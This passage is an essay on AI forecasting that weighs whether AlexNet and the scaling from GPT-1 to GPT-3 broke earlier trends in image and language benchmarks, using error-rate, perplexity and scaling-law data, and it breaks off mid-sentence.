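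A difference of one point could easily have come from changes to the contest. The organisers changed 321 of the 1,000 categories between 2010 and 2011, and another 90 before 2012. The 2012 test may also have been harder. The Xerox group that won in 2011 with 25.8% error entered again in 2012 with the French institute INRIA and got 27.1%, even though it reported that its new way of training classifiers was about two points better than the previous year's. If the 2012 test was harder, the usual calculation understates AlexNet's lead.

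Two ways around this problem give different answers. The first is to compare methods on the same images. On the 2010 test images, that year's winning entry had an error rate of 28.2%, the best result published between then and AlexNet had 25.7%, and a single AlexNet network had 17.0%. Treating these as results from 2010, 2011 and 2012 puts AlexNet 2.5, 3.5 or 4.8 years ahead of trend on the three scales. These leads are slightly smaller than before, partly because the older methods averaged several models, while this AlexNet result came from one network.

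The other way is to compare AlexNet with what hand-designed features achieved in the same contest. Their lowest error rates over the three years were 28.2%, 25.8% and 26.2%, an average improvement of one point a year. AlexNet beat the last of these by 9.8 points, which is about ten years of progress at that pace. Using the logarithm or the reciprocal of the error rate instead gives about 13 or 17 years, respectively. These figures are too high if the 2012 test was harder, because the older methods would then have improved by more than one point a year. Their advantage is that they compare AlexNet with what the field was achieving without it.

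A longer record would help more than further arithmetic. PASCAL VOC started in 2005, and Girshick and colleagues wrote that its detection scores hardly moved between 2010 and 2012, with researchers making small gains by combining existing methods. A jump of 13.3 points after a plateau would probably count for many years of progress, but their comparison isn't a year-by-year record, so it can't be used to calculate how many. It was also published in November 2013, more than a year after AlexNet's win. Li similarly recalled that the 2010 winner was only slightly better than the best work elsewhere in the field.

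AlexNet therefore looks like a jump of three to ten years, and the lower half of that range is better supported. By the three-year threshold suggested earlier, that is enough to spoil a ten-year forecast, though only barely on some scales. Later results strengthen the case for a massive break. On the logarithmic scale, the winner's lead over the old trend grew from 4 years in 2012 to 12 in 2014 and 21 in 2017. At the old rate, the winning error would not have fallen to GoogLeNet's 6.7% until about 2026.

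### Whether the break came earlier

Other deep networks had been winning contests before AlexNet. Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012), at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, reported results in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* that February, eight months before Krizhevsky's presentation. Their method had much in common with AlexNet's. They trained convolutional networks with six to ten layers on GPUs, distorted the training images for variety, and averaged the answers of several networks.

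On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny colour photographs in ten categories, the group reduced the best known error from 18.5% to 11.2%. That is a 39% reduction, slightly larger than AlexNet's 37% improvement over its runner-up. On handwritten Chinese characters, they cut the error from 10.0% to 6.5%. Their networks had also won a 2011 traffic sign recognition contest with an error of 0.56%. According to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), an overview by Jürgen Schmidhuber, people made twice as many errors on the signs, and the best method without a neural network made six times as many.

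Schmidhuber's history of the field, *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), devotes one sentence to AlexNet, describing it as a variant of the networks his group had introduced in 2011. It also credits the group with winning eight international contests since 2009. Schmidhuber is not a neutral judge of who deserves the credit, but the technical connection is real. Krizhevsky and colleagues cited his Swiss group's work and compared their two-chip arrangement to the group's design.

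The usual reply is that the earlier wins were on easy problems. Schmidhuber himself called traffic signs a "highly restricted" domain and wrote that children were still much better at recognising patterns in general. Malik recalled that vision researchers regarded CIFAR and the standard set of handwritten digits as "toy datasets". He had told Hinton that only results on the real-world images these researchers worked with would convince them.

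The Swiss group's set of Chinese characters had about 940,000 training images in 3,755 categories, nearly as many images as the ImageNet contest and more categories. But the images were far simpler. Each was a single character on a square 48 pixels wide, and AlexNet's input had about 65 times as many numbers. In a photograph, the object may also be partly hidden, seen from an odd angle or surrounded by clutter. Before AlexNet, nobody had shown that deep networks could beat hand-designed features at naming a thousand kinds of object in such photographs.

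Speech recognition is another early candidate for a break from trend. Hinton's group trained a speech network on Nvidia's chips in 2009, and Understanding AI reports that the quality of the results surprised him. He told a conference of about a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy the chips. Two of his students, Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, then built AlexNet with him. The speech work was thus an early stage of the same development, and it suggests that deep networks were already improving quickly in more than one field before 2012.

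These precursors suggest that AlexNet's jump was partly a matter of timing. Deep networks seem to have been improving quickly for several years while hand-designed features improved slowly. But no team entered a deep network in the ImageNet contest in 2010 or 2011, so the contest's results didn't reflect the faster progress. If the Swiss group had entered in 2011, the record might have shown two moderate steps instead of one large one. The trend would still have become steeper, because deep networks were improving faster.

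They also make the break less surprising in hindsight. Someone who followed the smaller contests in 2011 could have plotted the two methods separately and expected one to overtake the other, much as a comparison of rockets and aeroplanes might have predicted the intercontinental missile. Most vision researchers evidently did not expect it. Li at first disbelieved AlexNet's result, because most of her colleagues considered neural networks obsolete. Krizhevsky and colleagues predicted in their paper that researchers could improve the results simply by waiting for faster chips and bigger datasets. They proved largely right over the next few years, although researchers also contributed better designs.

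### What "starting with AlexNet" can mean

The words "at substantial scale" matter in Greenblatt's claim because deep learning itself started much earlier and had already won contests. The claim is defensible if AlexNet was the first system to combine a large network, a large labelled dataset and cheap parallel chips on a problem that most of the field accepted as hard. After AlexNet, the best results in image recognition improved several times faster than before, and researchers abandoned the old methods within about two years.

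On this reading, the break took place over a few years and included the speech work of 2009, the traffic-sign contest of 2011, AlexNet and the PASCAL results of 2013. Anyone estimating how often breaks happen should count these as one. Counting them separately would treat one method's spread from task to task as a series of independent discoveries, and would make breaks look far more common than they are.

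The date of the break is clearest for image recognition. In 2013, most of the results were about images, so a forecaster had little basis for expecting every branch of AI to speed up at once. Whether language had its own break depends on what researchers did with these methods later in the decade, when they began training much larger networks on unlabelled text.

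## The case that scaled generative pretraining was a second break

In early 2018, most neural networks for language did a single task, such as judging whether a film review was favourable, and learned it from examples that people had labelled. Over the next two years OpenAI built GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3. By GPT-3, a single network could attempt a new task after reading a few examples in its input. People who count a second break from trend, as Greenblatt tentatively did, mean this change.

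### How next-token prediction works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the model takes in a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually came next more likely.

Suppose the text is "The kettle began to boil" and the model has read the first two words. It gives the correct next word, "began", a probability of 1/8. Having read "began", it gives "to" a probability of 1/2, and then it gives "boil" 1/4. The model's error on the passage, called the loss, is:

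loss = −(1/n) × Σ log P(uᵢ | the k tokens before uᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens predicted, uᵢ is the actual token at position i, and k is the number of earlier tokens the model can use. With logarithms to base 2, the three words contribute 3, 1 and 2, so the loss is 2 bits per token. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss. Here it is 4, so the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If more training raised the probability of "boil" to 1/2, the loss would fall to about 1.7 bits and the perplexity to about 3.2.

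Generative pretraining needs no human labels, because the text already contains the right answers. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, explains the usual argument for why guessing the next word should teach a model anything else. It follows the model's loss during training. A model that guesses characters at random has a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning which letters are common reduces this to around 5 bits, and learning to spell reduces it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, sentences start to make sense. People asked to predict English text reach about 0.7 bits.

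Models gain much of what readers would call understanding in the last part of this descent. A model that picks "he" or "she" at random for someone called Janelle scores less than 0.02 bits per character worse than one that always gets the pronoun right, though any reader would notice the mistake. On this argument, a model can predict text nearly as well as people do only by learning facts, logic and how people behave, and a small late fall in the loss may come with a large gain in ability. Gwern had never found the argument convincing on its own, because the world might not have contained enough text, or the models might have kept learning surface patterns indefinitely.

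### GPT-1

*Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, a 2018 OpenAI paper by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, described the model now known as GPT-1. The model used the transformer design introduced in 2017.

The central step in a transformer is attention, which combines information from different places in the text. Each token enters a layer as a list of numbers, and the network multiplies this list by three sets of learned weights to produce three new lists, called the token's query, key and value. To predict the word after "The dog that chased the cats", the network compares the query of the last token with the key of every token so far, by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. A high total means a good match. The network converts the totals into positive shares that add up to 1, then averages the tokens' values using these shares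 as weights. Most of the weight might fall on "dog", which would make "was" more likely than "were", even though "cats" is closer.

GPT-1 had about 117 million weights and twelve layers, each of which carried out twelve of these attention calculations in parallel. It was a decoder, so each position could use only itself and earlier positions, and the model had no access to the word it was predicting. The researchers trained it on more than 7,000 unpublished novels and other books, because books contain long unbroken passages. Training took a month on one machine with eight GPUs, according to a Chinese translation of OpenAI's June 2018 announcement. That came to 0.96 petaflop/s-days, or about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations.

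After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned the model for each task by continuing its training on that task's labelled examples, usually for only three passes. They added one small output layer and rearranged the input to suit the model. For a multiple-choice question, they made a string for each possible answer, containing the passage, the question and that answer, and the model scored each string. Earlier researchers had often designed a new network for each type of task.

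The table gives GPT-1's scores on the twelve datasets in the paper. All the scores are out of 100, but the scoring method differs between datasets.

| Task | Dataset | Best earlier score | GPT-1 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | MultiNLI | 80.6 | 82.1 | +1.5 |
| | SNLI | 89.3 | 89.9 | +0.6 |
| | SciTail | 83.3 | 88.3 | +5.0 |
| | QNLI | 82.3 | 88.1 | +5.8 |
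| | RTE | 61.7 | 56.0 | −5.7 |
| School exam questions about a passage | RACE | 53.3 | 59.0 | +5.7 |
| Choosing the right ending for a story | Story Cloze | 77.6 | 86.5 | +8.9 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | MRPC | 86.0 | 82.3 | −3.7 |
| | QQP | 66.1 | 70.3 | +4.2 |
| | STS-B | 81.0 | 82.0 | +1.0 |
| Is a sentence grammatical? | CoLA | 35.0 | 45.4 | +10.4 |
| Is a review favourable? | SST-2 | 93.2 | 91.3 | −1.9 |

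GPT-1 set records on nine of the twelve datasets it was tested on. Ensembles of models had held four of the previous records. The median improvement was about three points.

The researchers also tested which parts of the method mattered. The full model averaged 74.7 on eight of the tasks. The average fell to 59.9 without pretraining, but only to 69.1 when they kept pretraining and replaced the transformer with an older kind of network. In this experiment, pretraining contributed more than the transformer did.

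One smaller experiment anticipated later work by testing the model without fine-tuning. To classify a review, the researchers added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. They devised similar methods for other tasks, and scores rose steadily as pretraining went on. The model was learning some of these skills just from predicting text.

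### From fine-tuning to prompts

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described GPT-2 as a "direct scale-up" of GPT-1, with more than ten times the weights and trained on more than ten times the text. The text came from 8 million web pages linked from Reddit. To filter out low-quality pages, OpenAI kept only links that had earned at least three points from other users.

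Ordinary web pages contain many incidental examples of tasks being done. A news story might quote a politician in French and then give the English after the words "which translates as". Radford, Wu and colleagues speculated in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that a large enough model would learn to do the tasks demonstrated in its training text, because doing them would help it predict the text. They tested this without any fine-tuning, conveying the task through the model's input, now usually called the prompt. To get a summary, they put an article in the prompt and added "TL;DR:", which internet users write before summarizing a long text.

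GPT-2's results were promising as research, but the researchers judged it "far from use-able" without fine-tuning. On CoQA, a set of conversations about a passage, it scored 55, matching or beating three of the four comparison systems, which had trained on more than 127,000 labelled questions. The best system was approaching the human score of 89. GPT-2's summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article, and it correctly answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions. Its French-to-English translations scored 11.5 on a standard scale, against 33.5 for the best system that had learned without translated examples. Even that score surprised the researchers, because they had tried to remove pages in other languages and had left only about 10 megabytes of French.

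In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) kept almost the same design and made it more than a hundred times larger. Their model, GPT-3, could often learn a task from examples in its prompt, which they called in-context learning. For example, if the prompt lists several English words with their French translations and then one English word alone, the model continues the pattern by supplying the French. Its weights don't change, so the next user can give the same model a different task.

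The paper distinguished three versions of this. In the few-shot setting, the prompt contains as many examples as fit, usually 10 to 100. The one-shot setting allows one example, and the zero-shot setting allows only an instruction. GPT-2's translation test had already used examples in the prompt, but the method worked better in 2020.

| | GPT-1 | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Announced | June 2018 | February 2019 | May 2020 |
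| Weights | 117 million | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Training text | more than 7,000 books | 8 million web pages (40 gigabytes) | 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages |
| Training compute (operations) | 8 × 10¹⁹ | not published | 3 × 10²³ |
| Longest input | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Main way of giving it a task | fine-tuning | a prompt | a prompt with examples |

GPT-3 answered 71.2% of TriviaQA questions correctly in the few-shot setting. The previous best was 68.0%, from a system that had trained on the task and could search 21 million documents, whereas GPT-3 answered from what was stored in its weights. On LAMBADA, which asks for the missing last word of a passage, GPT-3 got 86.4% right, up from a previous best of 68.0%. It also got 80.2% of three-digit additions right. Memorisation can't account for much of that, since a search of the training text found only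 17 of the 2,000 test problems.

GPT-3 was still worse than fine-tuned systems on many tests. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, it scored 79.3%, while the best fine-tuned system scored 85.6%. GPT-3 could hardly ever spell a word backwards, even when given a hundred examples.

### Why some people count a second break

In 2018, a company that wanted software to sort complaints, summarise reports and translate letters needed three sets of labelled examples and usually three models. With GPT-3 it could use one model and three prompts, though often with some loss of accuracy. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Schneider (2022), in *Foundation models in brief*, distinguished these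 models sharply from earlier deep learning and suggested that a few very large models might replace many specialised ones. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) called the arrival of foundation models a "sweeping paradigm shift", most notably in language processing. Both papers also warned that if most language software depends on one or two models, a flaw in a model can cause the same failure in every product that uses it.

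*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes progress in AI methods as a "ladder of generality", on which each rung reduces the work of getting a computer to do something new. Ordinary machine learning saves people from writing out the rules for a task, but they still have to collect examples. Pretrained models are on a separate rung above deep learning because they need far fewer examples or none. This supports the claim that pretraining was a different kind of advance from AlexNet. It is weaker support for a break from trend, because the ladder doesn't show how quickly methods improved, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to spread gradually.

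Pretraining also removed a limit on how much data a network could learn from, because people no longer had to label the data. Labelling ImageNet's photographs had taken two years. Brown and colleagues noted that fine-tuning a language model typically required thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each new task. In generative pretraining, each token serves as the label for the text before it. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, and its developers had enough web text to avoid repeating most of it.

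With that limit gone, it made sense to spend much more on computing. GPT-3's training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days by Gwern's account, roughly 3,800 times as much as GPT-1's two years earlier. The loss kept falling along the curve that smaller models had followed, with at most a slight departure, so a developer could estimate roughly how much a bigger computing budget would reduce it. Gwern drew a much bolder conclusion, the strong scaling hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, once researchers have a design that works at any size, they can keep training larger networks on more varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to predict that data.

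Gwern contrasted this with a weaker version of the hypothesis, which he attributed to DeepMind, that researchers must still discover the right algorithm for each component of intelligence, such as memory or planning, before scaling it up. DeepMind and Google had the people and hardware to build something like GPT-3 and, in Gwern's view, lacked only the conviction. Five months after GPT-3 came out, nobody had announced a comparable model larger than Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which was a tenth the size of GPT-3.

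If Gwern was right, money alone doesn't explain the timing. GPT-3 cost around $5 million to train, by his estimate, and used about twice the computing that OpenAI had estimated for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program of 2017. AI developers could already afford training runs of nearly this size, but they had spent the money on other things. The growth in computing from GPT-1 to GPT-3 therefore came partly from language models catching up with game-playing programs. A forecaster who tracked only the largest training runs in AI would not have noticed anything unusual in 2020.

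The last part of the case concerns abilities that nobody had measured because no system had them. Brown and colleagues invented five scrambled-word puzzles to test whether GPT-3 could learn a task that was unlikely to be in its training data. One puzzle put a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word. GPT-3 recovered 8% of the words from an instruction alone, 45% after one example and 67% after a hundred. The researchers took this as a sign that it was learning the puzzle from the prompt, though they could not rule out that it was recognising a pattern from training. Users kept finding new uses for prompts. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), adding "Let's think step by step" was enough to get large models to reason through problems with decent accuracy.

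Some abilities appeared quite suddenly as models grew. A version of GPT-3 with 13 billion weights got fewer than 10% of three-digit additions right, while the full model got 80.2% right. Researchers disagree about whether such leaps are real or result from the scoring method. The leaps were also unusual, as Brown and colleagues found that scores on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with size.

If in-context learning was a break from trend, the size of the jump can't be expressed in years of progress, because there was no earlier record from which to calculate a yearly rate. The first few-shot score on a new test is bound to look unprecedented.

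LAMBADA does have an earlier record, which allows a rough estimate of how far ahead of trend GPT-3 was. The best score rose from 63.2% with GPT-2 in February 2019 to 68.0% with Turing-NLG a year later. At that pace, GPT-3's 86.4% came about 3.6 years early, or about 5.9 years early if the trend is measured on the logarithm of the error rate. Much of this lead came from examples in the prompt, which showed that the answer had to be a single word. Without them, GPT-3 scored 76.2%, which was only 1.5 years early on the first measure and 1.9 on the second.

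These figures resemble AlexNet's and share their weakness of relying on a two-point trend. Some of the test passages also appeared in GPT-3's training text, though Brown and colleagues found that this made little difference. GPT-2 and Turing-NLG were themselves scaled-up pretrained models, so the calculation compares GPT-3 with the trend within the new method. It may therefore understate GPT-3's lead over what the field would have achieved without pretraining.

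Gwern thought that most benchmarks had missed the change, and that scores like these would not lead a reader to expect GPT-3's jokes, poems and mostly working programming tutorials. He may well be right, but a case based on impressions that benchmarks can't capture is hard for others to check. Brown and colleagues did run one test closer to ordinary use, in which about 80 people tried to tell real news articles of around 200 words from ones GPT-3 had written. They were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 86% when a deliberately bad model had written the fake ones.

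Pretraining fits Greenblatt's narrower definition, which concerns the automation of software engineering, more easily than AlexNet does. GPT-3 could write some working code without specific training in programming, and training for the models now used to write software professionally still begins with generative pretraining.

### What people expected

OpenAI's researchers expected improvement from the beginning. They had trained GPT-1 with one ordinary machine and a few thousand books, and when OpenAI announced it in 2018, it said there was a lot of room to improve with more computing and data. In 2019 OpenAI again expected gains from both, and predicted that systems like GPT-2 would lead to writing assistants, more capable dialogue agents and translation learned without translated examples, all of which arrived within a few years.

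These forecasts included a direction but no dates or scores, and OpenAI's researchers also had doubts. Radford and colleagues wrote in the GPT-2 paper that they did not know whether more data and a larger model would make up for reading text only from left to right. BERT, a 2018 Google model that predicted missing words from the text on both sides, had shown that reading in one direction was a disadvantage.

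Other researchers thought that scaling was running out. Brown and colleagues quoted critics who had noticed in 2020 that doubling the size of the best model had added only 1.5 points on LAMBADA, and who concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". GPT-3 was about ten times larger than the previous record holder, or a little over three doublings, so at 1.5 points per doubling it would have scored about 73%. It scored 76.2% from an instruction alone, about three points higher. The real surprise was the 86.4% it reached with examples in the prompt, because the critics had extrapolated the effect of model size reasonably well but missed this new way of using the model.

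Gwern had made a similar mistake. He had concluded from the large models of 2019 and early 2020 that the curves were beginning to bend, and thought that by the time models reached 100 billion weights, it might be hard to justify making them larger. When GPT-3 appeared, he wrote that most people shared his surprise and that he knew of nobody who had predicted the result quantitatively.

He was scathing about experts who had assured people in the mid-2010s that brute force would never work. They never gave numbers, which was part of his complaint and also means that nobody can now calculate how wrong they were. He wrote his account after GPT-3 to argue that the sceptics had been refuted, so it is not a neutral survey of opinion. He credited a few people with foresight, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1998 expected cheap computers to approach human ability in the 2020s and progress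 to become much faster as they did.

GPT-3's loss didn't surprise anyone who had fitted a curve to smaller models, but nobody could translate a loss into a list of abilities. Gwern calculated that GPT-3 had roughly halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, and answered "I don't know" when he asked what a further fall of 30% would bring. His calculation mistakenly compares a GPT-2 figure in base-2 logarithms with a GPT-3 figure in natural logarithms. In natural logarithms GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the fall was about a quarter, and even that compares results on different texts. If anything, the correction strengthens the point, because a smaller fall in loss accompanied the same gain in ability.

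There is some evidence that written forecasts missed the change, but not much. Many informed people were surprised by how well GPT-3 worked. The developers who had bet on scale were less surprised, and hardly anyone in either group had written down a numerical forecast.

### Whether the break began in 2018 or 2020

Greenblatt dates his second candidate from GPT-1, but few people would have called GPT-1 a break when it came out. AlexNet beat its closest rival by 10.9 points, or 9.8 without the extra training photographs, in a contest the field already followed. GPT-1 improved on earlier records by a median of about three points and fell short of them on three of the twelve datasets. It needed labelled examples for every task. Its developers acknowledged that others had already pretrained and fine-tuned language models, although with older kinds of network.

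GPT-3's results were much more striking, but its approach contained little that was new in 2020. Brown and colleagues described it as a fairly straightforward scaling up of GPT-2's model, data and training. Gwern called the design obsolete, and meant it as a reason to expect more progress.

The candidate is therefore the scaling between 2018 and 2020, starting with GPT-1. Anyone estimating how often breaks happen should count the three GPT models once, as with AlexNet and the contests around it. Spread over two years, the change looks less like a jump and more like a steeper slope, which would still be a break if it lasted. But supporters of this second break must accept that spending vastly more on a known method can break a trend. A forecaster who thinks a break requires a new idea would have to look for one before GPT-1, in the transformer or in earlier experiments with pretraining.

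## The case that pretraining continued the deep learning trend

Someone who counts only AlexNet as a break can accept GPT-3's results but deny that they began anything new. On this view, researchers learned after 2012 that large networks kept improving with more data and computing power, and then applied them to one field after another. Language took longer than images partly because labelled text was scarce. Pretraining reduced the need for labelled text, and researchers had been working on it for years before GPT-1.

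### Pretraining before GPT-1

For years, the most common use of unlabelled text was to make word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, and an algorithm adjusts the lists until words that appear in similar contexts have similar numbers. A program that sorts film reviews can then treat "superb" much like "excellent", even if only one of them appears in its labelled examples. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) described such vectors as an integral part of language systems. But each word had only one vector, so "bank" had the same vector whether it meant the side of a river or a business that lends money. The vectors also supplied only the network's first layer, and the other layers started from random weights.

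Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, pretrained the whole network. They used a recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time and carries forward a running summary of what it has read. They trained it on unlabelled text, either to predict the next word or to reproduce a passage it had just read, and then fine-tuned it on labelled examples. On IMDb film reviews, a network that started from random weights misclassified 13.5%, and one that started from word vectors misclassified 10.0%. Next-word pretraining cut the error to 7.6%, according to the paper's table, though its text gives 9.0%. Pretraining to reproduce passages cut it to 7.2%, below the previous record of 7.4%.

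Dai and Le also found that more unlabelled text helped. On short reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, their passage-reproducing network had an error of 20.3% without outside text, 18.6% after pretraining on IMDb reviews, and 16.7% after pretraining on 7.9 million Amazon reviews. A network that took only word vectors from the Amazon reviews did much worse, at 23.3%. So Dai and Le, both at Google, had published the basic method of GPT-1 about two and a half years before GPT-1, with early evidence that more data improved it.

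Other researchers built on this. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) reported that pretraining with a recurrent language model was very effective on every dataset tested, and its method reduced the IMDb error to 5.9%. In January 2018, Howard and Ruder reduced it to 4.6% with ULMFiT (*Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*). They pretrained a recurrent network on 103 million words of Wikipedia, continued its training on text from the target task, and then trained it on labelled examples, starting with the last layer and gradually adding earlier ones so that the network would not forget what it had learned. With 100 labelled reviews, ULMFiT matched a network trained from scratch on ten times as many, or a hundred times as many when it could also use 50,000 unlabelled reviews.

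The following month, *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) described ELMo, which gave a word a different vector in each sentence. ELMo used recurrent language models trained on about 30 million sentences, forwards and backwards. With its vectors added, existing systems for six tasks beat the best earlier single model on every task, by a median of 1.2 points. GPT-1's median gain four months later was about three points, on a different set of tasks.

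Radford and colleagues named Dai and Le's work and ULMFiT as the closest to their own. They thought the recurrent networks in both had trouble using words from far back in the text, and they used a transformer instead.

Howard and Ruder had taken fine-tuning from image recognition, where it had become routine in the years after AlexNet. They called language modelling a "counterpart of ImageNet" for text, and expected results to improve as researchers built better language models. On this account, pretraining was an ordinary deep learning technique that reached language a few years late. Their method, ULMFiT, already pretrained on text without human labels, so doing without labels can't make GPT-1 the start of a break.

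### The gains of 2018

Google released BERT, a transformer, in October 2018. Devlin and colleagues trained it by picking 15% of the tokens in each passage, hiding most of those, and having the model predict the originals from the words on both sides, so this wasn't generative pretraining in the strict sense. The smaller version of BERT had 110 million weights, about as many as GPT-1, and nearly the same design, except that it could use words on both sides. The larger version had 340 million weights.

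The table compares GPT-1 and BERT with earlier systems on four benchmarks. GLUE averages scores across several language tasks. In SQuAD, systems answer questions about a passage, and in SWAG they choose the most plausible continuation of a sentence. The earlier scores come from Devlin and colleagues, Peters and colleagues, Radford and colleagues, and Williams, Nangia and Bowman, who created MultiNLI.

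| Benchmark | About a year earlier | Best rival result | GPT-1 | Larger BERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiNLI | 72.4 | 80.6 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 87.4 | 91.7 | not reported | 93.2 |
| GLUE | no record | 74.0 | 75.1 | 82.1 |
| SWAG | no record | 59.2 | 78.0 | 86.3 |

On MultiNLI, other methods gained 8.2 points in about a year, then GPT-1 added 1.5 and BERT another 4.6. The earlier methods removed 30% of the initial errors, and GPT-1 and BERT together removed 31% of the errors that were left within months. This suggests that the pace roughly doubled. The speed-up may have been larger, because the earlier methods started from the dataset's first baseline, which was probably easy to beat.

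SQuAD gives more support to the one-break view. Between November 2017 and December 2018, the best score among BERT's rivals rose by 4.3 points, and BERT beat that score by 1.5 points. The leading rivals had no up-to-date public descriptions, so some may have used pretrained networks too.

Small gains on an old benchmark can also be misleading. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus* (Williams et al., 2018) reported that the best model on SNLI, an older test of the same skill as MultiNLI, was already within a few points of human accuracy. GPT-1's gain of 0.6 points on SNLI is therefore a poor measure of how good the model was.

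The SWAG results are the hardest of these to reconcile with steady progress. GPT-1 beat a system using ELMo by almost 19 points, and a few months later BERT slightly exceeded a human expert's score of 85.0. But SWAG was new, so nobody can tell how fast scores would have risen without these models.

BERT accounts for most of the improvement on GLUE, so benchmark scores are stronger evidence for a break in October 2018, when BERT was released, than in June, when GPT-1 was.

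Devlin and colleagues also trained BERT models of six sizes, with between 3 and 24 layers. Each increase in size made the model better at predicting the hidden words and more accurate on all the tasks in the comparison. MultiNLI accuracy rose from 77.9% to 86.6%. The researchers wrote that people had long known that larger models were better at translation and at predicting text, but they believed they were the first to show convincingly that extreme size also helped on tasks with very few labelled examples.

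### Perplexity from recurrent networks to GPT-3

Perplexity has a longer record than most language benchmarks, and it measures what pretraining improves. Lower perplexity is better. For many years the usual test set was the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text. The table draws on papers by Mikolov and Zweig for 2012, Zaremba and colleagues for 2014, and Merity and colleagues for 2017, and on OpenAI's papers for the rest.

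| Year | Model | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | Recurrent network | 124.7 |
| 2014 | Larger recurrent network with dropout | 78.4 |
| 2017 | AWD-LSTM, the recurrent network used in ULMFiT | 57.3 |
| 2018 | Best result before GPT-2 | 46.5 |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 35.8 |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 20.5 |

From 2012 to 2018, perplexity fell by about 15% a year. At that rate it would have reached 39.4 in 2019 and 33.4 in 2020. The series is fairly smooth through GPT-2, which was about seven months ahead of the trend, and then falls faster, with GPT-3 about three years ahead. Three years is roughly AlexNet's lead on the scale where that lead is smallest.

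The comparison is imperfect because the earlier models trained on the Treebank's own text, about a million words, while the GPT models trained on a vast amount of other text and not on the Treebank.

On the One Billion Word benchmark, by contrast, GPT-2 did worse than a recurrent network from 2016. GPT-2's perplexity was 42.2, while Peters and colleagues gave 30.0 for the recurrent network. The benchmark consists of shuffled sentences, so a model can't benefit from being good at using long passages. Brown and colleagues didn't test GPT-3 on it, because much of the benchmark was in the model's training text.

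A defender of the one-break view can reply that GPT-3's perplexity should be compared with what we would expect from the amount of computing it used, rather than with the trend over time. GPT-3 used far more computing than GPT-1, so we should expect it to be ahead of the trend over time.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from the resources used to train it. The simplest version for training compute is a power law:

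L = (C₀ ÷ C)^α

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and C₀ and α are constants that researchers estimate from models they have already trained. With an exponent α of 0.05, ten times as much compute cuts the loss by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. A hundredfold increase cuts it by 21%, and halving it takes about a million times as much compute. The returns diminish, but each tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by the same proportion, so the points form a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

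Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu published such laws in December 2017, six months before GPT-1, in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They trained networks on increasing amounts of data for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and found that error followed a power law in all four. The exponents ranged from about 0.07 to 0.35, so ten times the data cut error by 15% to 55%. Language modelling was at the low end. A better network design usually lowered error at every data size without increasing the exponent.

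This is good evidence for a single trend, because one kind of formula described results on both images and text before GPT-1 existed. But Hestness and colleagues' result on model design limits the argument. A design that moves the line down gives anyone who adopts it a one-time jump, and a law fitted to the old design can't predict when the jump will happen.

In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found power laws for transformers in model size, data and compute, with an exponent of about 0.05 for compute. Some of the trends covered more than seven orders of magnitude, meaning that the largest value was over ten million times the smallest. With GPT-3, OpenAI's fitted line became:

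L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here C is in petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.73. Its actual loss was slightly higher, so on this measure GPT-3 was not ahead of the trend.

People who count two breaks can reply that a law fitted in 2020 does not show that anyone could have extrapolated from 2017. Hestness and colleagues' work weakens this reply but doesn't defeat it. Their law covered loss on a given kind of data. It did not indicate that a lower loss would let one model do many tasks from a prompt, or that OpenAI would increase its spending so quickly.

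A smooth curve is also compatible with a break, since it may show only the new trend. The error rates of ImageNet winners fell fairly steadily after 2012, but that isn't evidence against a break in 2012. A curve can show that pretraining continued the old trend only if it covers the years before pretraining as well as after. The Penn Treebank series covers both periods, and it bends at GPT-3.

Researchers have also had to revise the laws. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times as much compute to make their models about five times larger and to use less than twice as much data. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Their formula was:

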